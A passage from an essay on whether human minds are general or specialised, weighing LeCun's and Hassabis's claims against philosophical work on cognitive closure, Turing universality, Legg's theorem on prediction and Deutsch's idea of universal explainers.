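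So LeCun was right to suspect that apparent disorder can hide structure. But physicists worked out how it does so, described it with ordinary concepts and, in Hahn's experiment, made it visible. Heat therefore involves signals people can't sense and a task, tracking every molecule, that they can describe but not perform.

He may have meant a structure that no human could describe. If it affected anything that instruments can measure, some of physicists' predictions should fail, but the assumption that molecules move more or less at random has worked very well since Jean Perrin's experiments on tiny floating grains in 1908. If it affected nothing measurable, it is hard to name anything that humans fail to do because they can't see it. The structure might have effects that nobody has measured yet, but people could still discover them.

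### Problems, mysteries and closed minds

Several philosophers have argued more generally that some truths are beyond human understanding. In 1975 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, from *mysteries*, which they are not. He compares people to rats, which can learn many mazes but could never learn one where the right path turns at every prime-numbered junction. Jerry Fodor used the phrase *epistemic boundedness* for much the same idea.

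Chomsky also argues that the structure that allows a mind to discover some things must prevent it from discovering others. LeCun draws a similar conclusion from the no-free-lunch theorems, and the argument is a good reason to expect some kind of limit. But a bias against a theory may only make the theory slower to learn, as with the coin-flipping predictor that starts with the wrong expectation and gradually corrects it. Chomsky's argument holds only if there are some biases that no amount of evidence or teaching could overcome.

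The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) that consciousness is an example of this. He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to grasping that property. A mind can still grasp things it can't perceive, as physicists do with radio waves. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has sensed, as David Hume thought human ideas were. That mind would never understand atoms, and the physical world might permanently puzzle it.

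McGinn wants to establish three claims:

1. The brain has some natural property that explains how it produces consciousness.
2. Humans are cognitively closed to that property.
3. So consciousness seems miraculous only because of a limit in us, and nothing about it is really miraculous.

McGinn supports the first claim by saying that the alternative is to accept miracles or unexplained brute facts. He spends most of his effort on the second. He thinks there are two places to look for the missing property, our own experience and the brain. Introspection reveals our experiences but never how they depend on the brain. Our senses present the brain as an object in space, and McGinn thinks no spatial property could ever make it clear why a brain has experiences.

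Scientists also infer things they can't perceive. McGinn replies that they do this by extending what they do perceive, as when they think of molecules as very small objects. In any case, he argues, they need only physical concepts to explain physical facts about the brain, so they will never need to bring in consciousness or the property that explains it.

He also argues that a complete theory of how brains produce experience would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation. To understand that explanation, he says, people would have to know what the experience is like, and they can't. He concludes that even a theory that worked for humans couldn't be extended to bats and Martians.

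The second claim has a gap. McGinn considers data about the brain and data about experience separately, but he also says that we observe correlations between the two, and a theory could try to explain those correlations. Researchers collect this kind of data when they scan people's brains while the people report what they see. McGinn might still doubt that anyone could form the right concepts, but his argument that we never need consciousness to explain physical data doesn't apply to data that already include it.

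*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* raises a different objection. In it, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) distinguish two meanings of "understand". People understand something in the world if they can represent it accurately, and they understand a theory if it makes intuitive sense to them. Someone can have either kind of understanding without the other:

| | Some theory makes intuitive sense | The true theory never makes intuitive sense |
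|---|---|---|
| People can find the true theory | The circulation of the blood | Perhaps quantum superposition |
| People can't find the true theory | People are satisfied with a false theory | What McGinn believes about consciousness |

Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn shows only that people find consciousness bewildering, and wrongly concludes from this that they could never find the true theory of it. In quantum superposition, for example, a particle can in a sense be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody can really picture this, but physicists can still use Schrödinger's equation to describe how particles behave.

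This criticism is fair for part of his argument. He asks readers to imagine a property of the brain that would make them feel less mystified, which tests their intuition. But his argument about inference concerns whether scientists could form the necessary concept at all, so he doesn't simply confuse the two meanings. Vlerick and Boudry also accept that they haven't shown the human mind is open to everything.

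The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that McGinn's comparison with monkeys fails. A monkey can't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, so it isn't puzzled by them, but people understand questions about consciousness well enough to be puzzled. McGinn's paper contains a possible reply, which is that a mind can recognise a problem without being able to solve it, as young children often do. Dennett's point therefore doesn't prove that people can find the answer. It does show that McGinn's case is very different from the illusion claim, because if McGinn is right, people noticed this limit centuries ago.

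McGinn also doubts that greater intelligence would help. He thinks that even descendants with much larger brains would be unable to solve the problem if they formed their concepts through perception and introspection, as we do. He leaves open whether any possible mind could solve it. If none could, our failure to solve it would not be evidence that humans are more specialised than other minds.

It is unclear whether these limits apply to people who use tools. Boudry and his co-authors (2023) distinguish bare brains from brains that use what they call mind-extension devices. They think people can combine these devices in endlessly many ways, and they challenge anyone who declares a mystery permanent to show that no possible combination would bring it closer to a solution. Nobody could show this without surveying all possible tools, which is impossible. McGinn (1993) admits at the opening of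 his book that his hypothesis can't be demonstrated in the usual way, and he asks only for "mere respect".

In a separate paper, Boudry and Vlerick find nothing in the pessimists' arguments to suggest that human understanding has an "outer wall". They may be right, but the lack of a good reason to suspect a wall is not itself a good reason to think there isn't one. Past failed predictions are a reason for caution. John Locke, for example, thought that people could never have a true science of matter, because their senses limit their ideas of it too much. McGinn himself says that Locke now looks wrong about this.

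### Unconceived theories

In 2006, the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford used the history of science to argue for a different limit. He points out that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives to their theories that later scientists accepted. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, didn't consider anything like quantum mechanics. He sees no reason to think today's scientists are better at imagining all the serious alternatives, so there are probably some that nobody has thought of.

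This argument is stronger than one from mere possibility because it relies on actual cases. Stanford uses it to question whether people should believe their best theories are true. It also supports part of step 1. When scientists compare their theory with every alternative they can think of, they may miss the best one without any sign that something is wrong.

But it gives little support to the idea of permanent closure. In every case on Stanford's list, somebody eventually thought of the missing theory, and many students now learn it at university. The list would look the same if there were also theories no human could ever think of, because historians couldn't include them. The record therefore shows that people have had many temporary blind spots, but it can't show whether they also have permanent ones.

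### Nagel against Davidson

Thomas Nagel tries to show that permanent blind spots are possible. As Edward explains, Nagel asks his readers to imagine people who always have the mental age of a nine-year-old and can never understand some truths that other adults can. Beings whose minds were as far above ours might know truths that we could never grasp. Nagel also imagines one of these people wondering whether there are truths that nobody like him could understand. There would be such truths, and Nagel thinks there still would be if cleverer people had never existed.

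Nagel kept to this view in *Mind and Cosmos*, writing that the truth may be beyond us "in virtue of our intrinsic cognitive limitations" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2012). The astronomer Martin Rees makes a similar comparison with chimpanzees. The physicist David Deutsch rejects that comparison because he thinks human minds are universal.

Nagel's analogy is persuasive because it relies on differences between minds that everyone accepts. But it assumes that the step from us to the superior beings would be like the step from a nine-year-old to us. If human minds had crossed a threshold that gave them access to everything understandable, a superior mind might only be faster. The analogy makes it hard to treat the absence of superior beings as proof that we have crossed that threshold.

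A well-known argument by the philosopher Donald Davidson seems to rule out wholly alien ways of thinking. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) discusses the claim that different people might organise their experience with completely different concepts. He assumes that people share concepts if they can translate each other's languages, so a completely different set of concepts would belong to a language we couldn't translate at all. Davidson asks what could make us think it was a language.

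One answer is that its speakers use it to organise the world. Davidson replies that organising a closet means organising the things in it, such as shoes and shirts, and that the same is true of the world. The speakers would therefore have to pick out many of the same things we do, and we could then begin to translate their language.

Another answer is that their sentences fit the evidence, but Davidson says that a theory's fitting all possible evidence is the same as its being true. This leaves the idea of a language that is "largely true but not translatable". He thinks we can't make sense of this, because our understanding of truth depends on translation. For example, an English speaker can explain when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true by saying that it is true if and only if snow is white, which also translates the sentence.

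Davidson considers whether a chain of translators could solve the problem. He imagines that we can translate the language of Saturn, and the Saturnians can translate the language of Pluto, but we can't translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. They might tell us so, but then we would have to wonder whether we had understood them.

When part of a language resists translation, we can recognise the failure because we understand the rest. But Davidson says we can understand other people only if we assume they are right about most things. If a friend calls one type of sailing boat by the name of another, he may have misidentified the boat or he may use the word differently. We decide which explanation fits better with everything else we think he believes. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts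 or beliefs were radically different from our own.

Nagel takes Davidson to hold that everything real must be something people could conceive of. Edward objects that Nagel never answers Davidson's actual argument about truth and translation. He also thinks Davidson can accept much of what Nagel wants, including truths that we could state but not understand. A superior being might express its discoveries in words we could translate, but we might be as unable to understand the translation as a child is to follow an explanation of checkmate.

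Davidson could perhaps even accept that, if superior beings talked to us, we might understand them only in part, as Nagel's nine-year-olds understand other adults. The nine-year-olds understand most of what other adults say, such as talk about food, weather and where the shops are, so they can tell that a physics lecture is also speech, although they can't translate it. Davidson's argument counts against a language that is entirely alien, and a human blind spot doesn't require one.

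*In defence of a Dogma* (2004), a reply published in the journal Ratio, argues that Davidson's step from "there are no untranslatable languages" to "there are no alternative conceptual schemes" rests on an equivocation, and draws counterexamples to it from his own work. Even if the step is sound, Davidson's conclusion is about what people could recognise in other speakers. Someone who thinks the world exists independently of language can still hold that it contains facts that no speaker has concepts for.

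So the arguments don't rule out permanent blind spots, and Nagel's analogy makes them fairly plausible. But none of the arguments shows how many blind spots there are or how much they matter, which LeCun would need to know to conclude that humans are highly specialised.

### Whether feeling general is evidence

To test step 4, suppose that every general mind would feel general, and that every specialised mind would too, because it couldn't conceive of the tasks it would fail. Bayes' rule gives the effect of learning that humans feel general:

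new odds of being general = old odds × P(feels general, if general) / P(feels general, if specialised)

Both probabilities are 1, so the feeling doesn't change the odds. LeCun is therefore right that it doesn't support generality, but it doesn't support specialisation either. A speedometer stuck at 50 doesn't show that the car is travelling at some other speed. Calling human generality an illusion on this basis is misleading, because an illusion is a false impression and the argument shows only that the impression is unreliable.

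The two probabilities may also differ. A specialised mind might often come across tasks that it could describe but not perform, and begin to doubt that it was general. If only 80 per cent of specialised minds felt general, the feeling would be weak evidence, raising the probability of being general from 50 to about 56 per cent. The strength of the evidence depends on how many of a specialised mind's limits would be hidden from it, and the two sides disagree partly about that.

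LeCun told Fridman that people seem general to themselves because they can handle everything they are able to apprehend. Taken literally, this isn't true, because people can apprehend the task of reciting ten thousand digits backwards and know that they would fail. If people felt general only because they didn't know about such failures, they should stop feeling general when they learn about them. But many people know that computers play better chess and that dogs have a better sense of smell, and still think of themselves as general.

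Goldfeder and colleagues suspect that "the urge for self-flattery" also plays a part, which could explain why people still feel general despite so many known failures. Another explanation is that people may mean only that one person can learn to cook, drive and read a contract, and that no other animal can learn all three, not that they can do everything. That judgement about performance may be biased towards tasks people care about, but they can check it against what people and animals actually do, without relying on how general anyone feels.

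### Evidence from other minds and instruments

In the 1790s the Italian naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani found that blinded bats could still fly around obstacles. The Swiss surgeon Louis Jurine then found that they collided with things when he plugged their ears. This was puzzling, because the bats seemed to fly in silence. The explanation came in 1938, when Donald Griffin took some bats to the Harvard physicist George Pierce, who had built a device that could detect high-pitched sounds. The bats were calling loudly at pitches no human could hear.

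For more than a century, people therefore had good evidence of a signal that they couldn't sense and hadn't identified. The bats succeeded in the dark at a task that anyone judging only by human experience would have called impossible, and the experiments with their ears suggested where to look for the signal.

Instruments can also reveal things that nobody was looking for. In 1896 the French physicist Henri Becquerel left uranium salts in a drawer on top of a wrapped photographic plate. When he developed the plate, he found a clear image, although no sunlight had reached the salts. People cannot sense ordinary levels of radioactivity, and nobody had known it existed.

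A method from proofreading shows how someone might estimate how many things remain unnoticed. Suppose one reader finds 20 errors in a text and another, working independently, finds 15, with ten errors on both lists. The second reader caught half of the first reader's errors, so she probably caught about half of all the errors. Her 15 would then be about half the total, which suggests that the text has about 30. Together the readers found 25, so they probably both missed about five. The mathematician George Pólya published this kind of estimate in 1976.

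The method works only if the readers don't tend to miss the same errors. If neither notices missing commas, the estimate will be too low. People can catch many of one another's individual mistakes, but all human brains have much the same design, so agreement between people is poor evidence that there is nothing they all miss. Bats and photographic plates are better checks on our senses because they respond to different things. A mind with a different design would be a good check on our concepts, which is one reason results from machines could be a useful test of closure.

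Slow progress is weaker evidence of a cognitive limit. *The end of inquiry?* raises the question of whether science would reach its limits suddenly, like hitting a brick wall, or gradually, like sinking into a swamp. If it happened gradually, each small advance would take more and more effort, but scientists might never be sure they could go no further. They would also find it hard to tell a limit of the human mind from a lack of money, poor instruments or a problem that is difficult for everyone.

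Edward's chess players have a better method. They test the child on easier positions and find that the child can understand some forced checkmates but never the complicated ones. The child could discover this limit too. If the players always correctly predicted who could force a win, but their explanations never made sense however often they repeated them, the child would have good reason to think that they understood something the child could not. Humans could learn about a permanent blind spot in the same way, if they met a mind whose predictions kept coming true and whose explanations no human could learn to follow. They would then know roughly where the blind spot was, but not what it contained.

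## What the universality of computation shows about human minds

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine, and nobody has since found a step-by-step method of calculation that can do anything the machine can't. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do everything it does. Hassabis relies on this when he says that brains are general "in the Turing Machine sense". Turing's work gives a reason to doubt that any mind could have a power of calculation that people lack, which it might seem to need if it could explain things no human could ever follow.

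### Turing's machines

A Turing machine works on an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that the machine is always in one of a finite number of states. It reads one square at a time. For each state and symbol, a table of rules gives what to write in the square, which way to move, and which state to enter next.

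For example, a machine that starts at the right-hand end of a binary number can add one to it with just two rules. If it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves one square to the left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops. On the number 1011 (eleven), it turns the last two 1s into 0s and the 0 before them into a 1, which leaves 1100 (twelve).

Turing based his machine on a person calculating on paper. According to Harvey Mudd College's *Turing Machines*, he argued that people can see only a limited number of squares on the paper at a glance and can be in only finitely many states of mind. The idea that such machines can carry out every step-by-step procedure became known as Turing's thesis. Alonzo Church independently proposed an equivalent claim (Tamburrini 1998, *Turing machines*). Nobody can prove Turing's thesis, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal idea. But Šekrst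 and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, point out that the many models of computation proposed since then are all equivalent to Turing's.

Turing also showed that one machine can do the work of all the others. This *universal machine* reads a coded copy of another machine's rules from its tape, along with that machine's data, and carries out the rules one by one. A universal machine can be simple enough to need only 22 rules, as the mathematician Yurii Rogozhin showed in 1996.

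Some tasks are impossible for any program. Turing proved, for example, that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The argument about human minds therefore covers only computable tasks, those that some program can do.

### The pencil-and-paper argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program.
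2. Every computable task has a program.
3. So no computable task is closed to people in principle.

LeCun accepts something very close to the first premise. In his December 2025 reply to Hassabis on X, he granted that a properly trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing complete, meaning able to compute whatever a universal machine can. Yet Goldfeder and colleagues, with LeCun as a co-author, call it "far from an obvious fact" that human brains are even approximately Turing complete. Both claims can be right, because a brain alone can't run a program that needs more memory than it has, and written notes provide extra memory. Šekrst and Skansi describe a child who multiplies 771 by 81 by writing down 771 and 61,680 and adding them to get 62,451. With the numbers written down, the child only has to think about a few digits at a time.

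Mistakes threaten the premise more than limited memory does. Someone who slips on average once in a thousand steps has about one chance in 22,000 of completing 10,000 steps without a slip. If they do every step three times and take the majority result, and the slips are independent, their chance rises to about 97 per cent. The physicist David Deutsch considers this kind of error correction essential to universality. *Book Review*, an online summary of his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, explains that small errors would otherwise build up until the results were useless. If the person dies before finishing, someone else can continue from the same square.

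The second premise is true by definition, but "computable" covers both less and more than one might expect. It leaves out physical tasks such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which takes hands as well as a program. In a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, published as Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch agrees that universal computation doesn't guarantee universal input and output.

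On the other hand, every finite table of questions and answers is computable, including LeCun's patternless functions of a million nerve fibres, because a program can list the answers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson applies this to conversation in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). If two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one decides that the other is conscious, a finite table could list a suitable reply to everything that might have been said by that point. The table would be far too big to fit in the observable universe, but it would still count as a program.

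The conclusion follows from the premises, but it sets a low bar for generality. Deutsch points out to Pinker that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer. If computational universality were enough for generality, that chip, with some extra memory, would be as general as a person.

### Following a program and finding one

The chip can run a washing machine only because someone wrote the program. Deutsch makes the same point about all universal machines. We can program them to speak any language, but they don't come with the knowledge to do so, and creating that knowledge is the hard part. Pinker adds that much of it has to come from experiments, such as clinical trials, which no amount of computing power can speed up.

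In the reply that The Decoder reports, Hassabis also said that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. This goes further than saying that the brain can run any program. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), his co-founder Shane Legg proved that no program can learn to predict every computable sequence of 0s and 1s, even with unlimited time, memory and data. A program learns a sequence, in Legg's sense, if it predicts each digit from the ones before it and eventually stops making mistakes.

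The proof constructs, for any learner, a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each digit is the opposite of what the learner predicts. The learner is wrong every time, but the sequence is computable, since a program only slightly longer than the learner can produce it by running the learner and flipping each prediction. A learner that guesses partly at random does no better than chance on a similar sequence.

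*Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if it eventually gets every computable pattern right. Legg proved that no computable predictor can do this. If the brain is an approximate Turing machine, as Hassabis says, then no human mind could learn every computable pattern from data, and his claim is false if he meant that one could. He may have meant the weaker claim that an architecture able to hold any program can be set up to predict any particular computable sequence. This is true, because every such sequence has a program that predicts it perfectly, but it concerns what someone could install in a mind rather than what the mind could learn for itself.

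The exception may not matter much in practice, because nobody is likely to meet a sequence designed to defeat their own brain. Legg also shows that learners can come arbitrarily close to universality. For any number n, some program can learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate, but such a learner must be at least roughly n bits long. A very general learner therefore has to be very complicated. Brains are complicated, but the result doesn't show how much of that complexity makes people more general.

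Finding a solution can be much harder than checking one, even when people know what they are looking for. Šekrst and Skansi imagine a conference organiser who has to choose 100 of 400 philosophers without inviting any two who can't stand each other. Checking a guest list means looking at 4,950 pairs, which takes less than an hour and a half at one pair a second. But there are about 2 × 10^96 possible lists (Šekrst and Skansi give a far smaller number, which seems to be a mistake). A supercomputer that checked 10^18 lists a second would need about 7 × 10^70 years to try them all, though cleverer methods could skip most of them.

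In the same way, someone with unlimited time could find a program for many tasks by trying every possible program, as long as they could recognise a correct answer. At one program a second, trying every 100-bit program would take about 4 × 10^22 years. Most computer scientists think that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it. Aaronson compares being able to solve all such problems quickly to everyone who can appreciate a great symphony being able to compose one. So the pencil-and-paper argument can also cover some kinds of discovery, but only if time is unlimited.

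### Following a program and understanding it

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules, and passes back characters that form excellent answers. The people outside think he is fluent, although he doesn't understand a word.

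Searle used this example to argue against the idea that running the right program is enough for understanding. *DIC/ISC/CRIA Seminar in Cognitive Informatics* describes the test he had in mind as a lifetime of conversation on any subject, with people who never notice anything odd. A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

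Philosophers still disagree about that reply, but both sides can accept that the man himself doesn't understand Chinese. This is a problem if the pencil-and-paper argument is meant to show that people can understand everything. If a superior mind had a theory of physics that we couldn't understand, someone could still work through that mind's program on paper. But as a participant in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues, that person would at best have helped to create a system that understood the physics.

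The same participant gives the example of himself in kindergarten, when he could probably have learned the rules of logic as a game with symbols. In one sense, he could then have carried out any computation. But he would have had no idea why he was doing it or how it related to anything else. If he had forgotten a rule, he couldn't have worked it out again, and he might not have noticed it was missing.

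People can also understand things they can't compute. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch said that the laws of physics might include a function that no program can evaluate. Physicists would then be unable to make some predictions, but they could name the function and study its properties.

Running the program is enough for a task that requires only the right output. The man in Searle's room does answer the questions, but very slowly. GPT-3, which is small by today's standards, needs roughly 350 billion arithmetic operations to produce one word or part of a word. At one operation a second, that would take him about 11,000 years. Šekrst and Skansi report that the philosopher Alasdair Urquhart criticised Searle for ignoring efficiency.

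### Whether slow counts as unable

At one step a second, 10^10 steps take about 317 years. A person working at that rate for 16 hours a day could complete about 1.5 billion steps in 70 years, which an ordinary laptop can do in about a second. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore say that, for people with real limits, the debate about Turing completeness is "missing the point".

Aaronson agrees that limits like these matter to philosophy. He argues that some differences in quantity are so vast that they amount to differences in kind, like the difference between writing down a thousand-digit number and counting to it. Computer scientists look at how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem, n. Here is how long two kinds of problem would take at one step a second:

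| Size of problem (n) | n² steps | 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | under 2 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 50 | 42 minutes | 36 million years |
| 100 | under 3 hours | 4 × 10^22 years |

A computer that does a billion steps a second would finish everything in the middle column almost instantly, but its speed helps little in the right-hand column. A person needs about 17 minutes for a problem of size 10. In that time the computer can solve one of size 40, but size 100 would take it about 40 trillion years. People and computers can both solve only small problems of this kind, so these problems are no evidence that people are especially specialised. Human slowness matters most for calculations that are long but manageable, such as adding up a billion numbers.

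A person computing with pencil and paper at one step a second is much slower than the brain. People recognise a friend's face in a fraction of a second, but working through the same neural activity by hand would take many lifetimes. The brain is very fast at some computations and extremely slow at others, which is a large part of what LeCun means when he calls it specialised. In his reply to Hassabis, he said that people are extremely inefficient at most computational problems. The universality argument doesn't rebut this point, because it ignores how long a computation takes.

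Whether being too slow at a task amounts to being unable to do it depends on the task. Turing wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by "slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic". Someone who needs an hour to decide whether a car is coming can't cross the road safely. But mathematicians were able to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, even though it took them about 350 years.

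### How bad people are at chess

Chess is LeCun's favourite example of a task that people do badly. The Decoder quotes him as saying "We suck" and explaining that people lack the speed and memory to explore enough possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues even say that Magnus Carlsen is "not objectively good at chess".

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. A player rated 400 points higher should score ten points for every one the opponent scores, with a win worth one point and a draw worth half. Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882 in 2014, the highest official rating any human had achieved. Lists that rate programs by their games against one another put Stockfish, one of the strongest, above 3,600. At those ratings, Carlsen at his best could expect about one point from 63 games. A club player rated 1,500 could expect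 about one point from 2,900 games against Carlsen, so Carlsen is closer to Stockfish than the club player is to him. The comparison with Stockfish is rough because human and program ratings come from separate groups of players.

These ratings only compare players with one another, but chess has an objective standard. The game is finite, so with perfect play every position is a win, a loss or a draw. Computers have worked out the result for all positions with up to seven pieces, but nobody knows how far Stockfish is from perfect play in positions with more.

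Goldfeder and colleagues seem instead to mean by "objective" that a computer can easily play much better. But what is easy for a computer depends on its resources. A strong program might look at 50 million positions a second. A person looking at one position a second would need about 16 years to get through what the program covers in ten seconds. Psychologists have found that chess masters seldom consider more than about a hundred positions before they move. Most programs would play much worse if they could look at so few, so Carlsen is extraordinarily good for the number of positions he considers.

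With enough paper and a printout of Stockfish's code, Carlsen could in principle work through the code by hand and play exactly as well as Stockfish, but he would run out of time in every game. Since chess is timed, being too slow amounts to being unable, and LeCun is right that people can't play like the best programs. Hassabis doesn't dispute this. He grants that Carlsen has finite memory and limited time to decide, and finds it remarkable that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering can play so well at all.

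### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch, who pioneered quantum computing, makes a much bolder claim in *The Beginning of Infinity*, that people can understand anything that can be explained. This is called *explanatory universality*. He thinks a good explanation accounts for what people observe and is hard to vary. *Book Review* gives an example of a bad explanation, that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold. Anyone could test it, but it doesn't explain why the dose should be one kilogram instead of two.

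Deutsch compares explanation to number systems. The ancient Greek system had a largest number, so people had to extend it whenever they needed a bigger one. With ten digits whose value depends on their position, people can write any number without inventing anything new. Deutsch thinks human minds made a similar jump. As The Deep Dish's *Book Review* puts it, the ability to create explanations is something "you either have or you don't".

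Martin Rees's comparison with chimpanzees suggests that some aspects of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond them. Deutsch's answer, which *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length, has three steps:

1. If our brains limit what we can understand, the limit is either one of speed and memory or one of some other kind.
2. People can overcome limits of speed and memory with tools, from pencil and paper to computers.
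3. A limit of any other kind would mean that part of the world can't be explained, and believing in that is like believing in the supernatural.

In the interview with Patel, Deutsch also considers whether aliens might have special brain hardware for concepts that we lack. Such hardware would still have to exchange electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain. A computer could compute the same signals, so he argues that people could add a device to their own brains that did the same job.

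The third step is the weakest. If only superhumans could explain something, it would still have an explanation. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make quantum theory supernatural. "No human could explain it" means the same as "it has no explanation" only if people can explain everything that has an explanation, which is what Deutsch is trying to prove.

*Book Review* describes how Deutsch also draws on research by Richard Byrne, who found that apes can copy complicated behaviour by breaking it into parts, without understanding why each part is needed. If apes can't create explanations at all, their failure with quantum theory doesn't suggest that people, who can, will run into a similar limit. This weakens Rees's comparison, but it doesn't show that people's ability to create explanations is unlimited. Deutsch himself says in the book that there could be other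 levels of universality, and that he only "tentatively" assumes there aren't.

Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults had such weak literacy that they struggled with tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip, and he asked whether all of them could learn quantum computing. Deutsch replied that they could, apart from people with brain defects, but that they lack the background knowledge and the motivation. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. When Patel pointed out that identical twins tend to have similar IQs even if they grow up apart, Deutsch suggested that adults might unknowingly treat the twins in similar ways.

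Deutsch may be right that most people could learn far more than they do. But if anyone who fails to learn something must lack motivation, knowledge or a healthy brain, no failure could count against his theory. He told Patel that the theory is philosophical and that no experiment could refute it. He believes it because he thinks that anyone who proposes a limit has to explain why it exists, and that nobody has done so convincingly. When the journalist John Horgan asked him about consciousness, he said that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery" (*Is Science Infinite?*, Scientific American).

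### Explanations too big to hold in mind

Rees offered such a reason in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), where he wrote that "being computable isn't the same as being conceptually graspable". His later essay, *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, gives the Mandelbrot set as an example. The test for whether a number belongs to the set is to start with zero, then repeatedly square the result and add the number. The number belongs if the results don't grow without limit. So −1 belongs, because the results alternate between 0 and −1, but 1 doesn't, because they go 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 and keep growing. Applying this rule to every point of a plane produces an endlessly detailed pattern. Rees says that nobody who had only the rule could visualise the pattern as they can a square.

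He is right about that, but the set isn't a very good example of something people can't understand. Anyone can look at a printout of it, and mathematicians have proved a good deal about it, including that it is in one piece. A more serious worry is that some explanations may make sense only to someone who can hold the whole explanation in mind at once.

Paper helps with multiplication because each step involves only a few digits. But suppose an explanation has 50 parts, each of which makes sense only in light of all the others. Paper can store the 50 parts, but by a common estimate people can keep only about four unrelated items in mind at once. They might check every connection and still not see why the explanation is true, and more time or paper wouldn't help. Something like this happened in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. Their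 proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians understand the strategy, but many found the proof unsatisfying because nobody could take in all the cases.

Deutsch could reply that good concepts pack a lot into a single item. He told Pinker that explaining why Napoleon lost at Waterloo takes ideas like strategy, tactics and numbers of soldiers, and that the movements of atoms would explain nothing. Rees similarly writes in his own essay that specialists understand how waves break by thinking about viscosity and turbulence, without needing to follow the molecules.

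In an experiment from around 1980, this packing helped a student raise his limit for remembering lists of digits from seven to about 80 over more than 200 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and treated groups of digits as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, his limit fell back to about six. He had learned to pack more into each item, apparently without increasing the number of items he could hold.

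People can hold only about four items in mind at once, but they can still understand very complicated things if the details can be packed into a few concepts. No one knows whether the details can always be packed this way. Deutsch could say that an account with 50 interconnected parts that nobody can simplify isn't an explanation, but that would make it true by definition that people can understand every explanation. A mind that could hold 400 items at once might find the same account perfectly clear.

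Deutsch's other reply, which he gave to Patel, is that if anyone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. The participant who described his kindergarten self accepts this. He thinks he could come to understand anything if someone added hardware to his brain so slowly and smoothly that he came to regard it as part of his mind. But he doubts that his future self could explain it all to his present self, any more than he could explain the physics of semiconductors to his kindergarten self.

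That makes explanatory universality a claim about what people could become, and by that standard other animals might qualify too. Deutsch told Patel that even an ape could probably have a full human intellect if someone rewired its brain neuron by neuron. He thinks the ape would need a new program, while people already have the right one and would need only more speed and memory. But extra memory might not be enough for a person to use 400 items held in mind at once. The rest of the brain might also have to work differently, in which case people would need a new program too.

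## What human cultural achievement shows

Deutsch's claim about what people could one day understand goes far beyond anything they have done so far. Hassabis also had a more modest argument, based on what people have already done. The Decoder quotes him as finding it amazing that humans could have invented chess and everything else in modern civilisation, "from science to 747s", with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. As a list of premises, the argument is:

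1. Humans invented chess, science and aircraft.
2. Human brains didn't evolve to do any of these things.
3. So human brains are general.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that a brain must be general if it can do something it didn't evolve to do. That premise is false as it stands. Dogs didn't evolve to catch frisbees, but many do it well because it is much like catching a low-flying bird. An achievement is good evidence of generality only if it is very unlike anything the brain evolved to do.

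Chess is the weakest of the three examples. People made up the rules and kept the versions they enjoyed, so the game was likely to suit human minds. Inventing a game also takes no skill at playing it. Anyone can propose chess on a thousand-by-thousand board and then play it badly. But aircraft designers can't choose the laws of physics, and a plane will crash if its design doesn't suit the way air behaves.

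The argument also shifts from "humans" in the first premise to "brains" in the conclusion. No single person invented chess, which grew out of an Indian game over about a thousand years. A Boeing 747 has about six million parts, and no one person could have designed them all. Generality may therefore belong to human culture rather than to the individual brain.

### Wallace's puzzle

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, accepted both of Hassabis's premises but drew a different conclusion. Pinker's *The cognitive niche* (2010) quotes an 1870 essay in which Wallace listed law, government, science and even chess as things that demand complicated reasoning. He argued that natural selection gives a species only the abilities it needs, and that hunter-gatherers needed a brain only slightly better than an ape's but had one "very little inferior to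 that of a philosopher". Wallace concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution.

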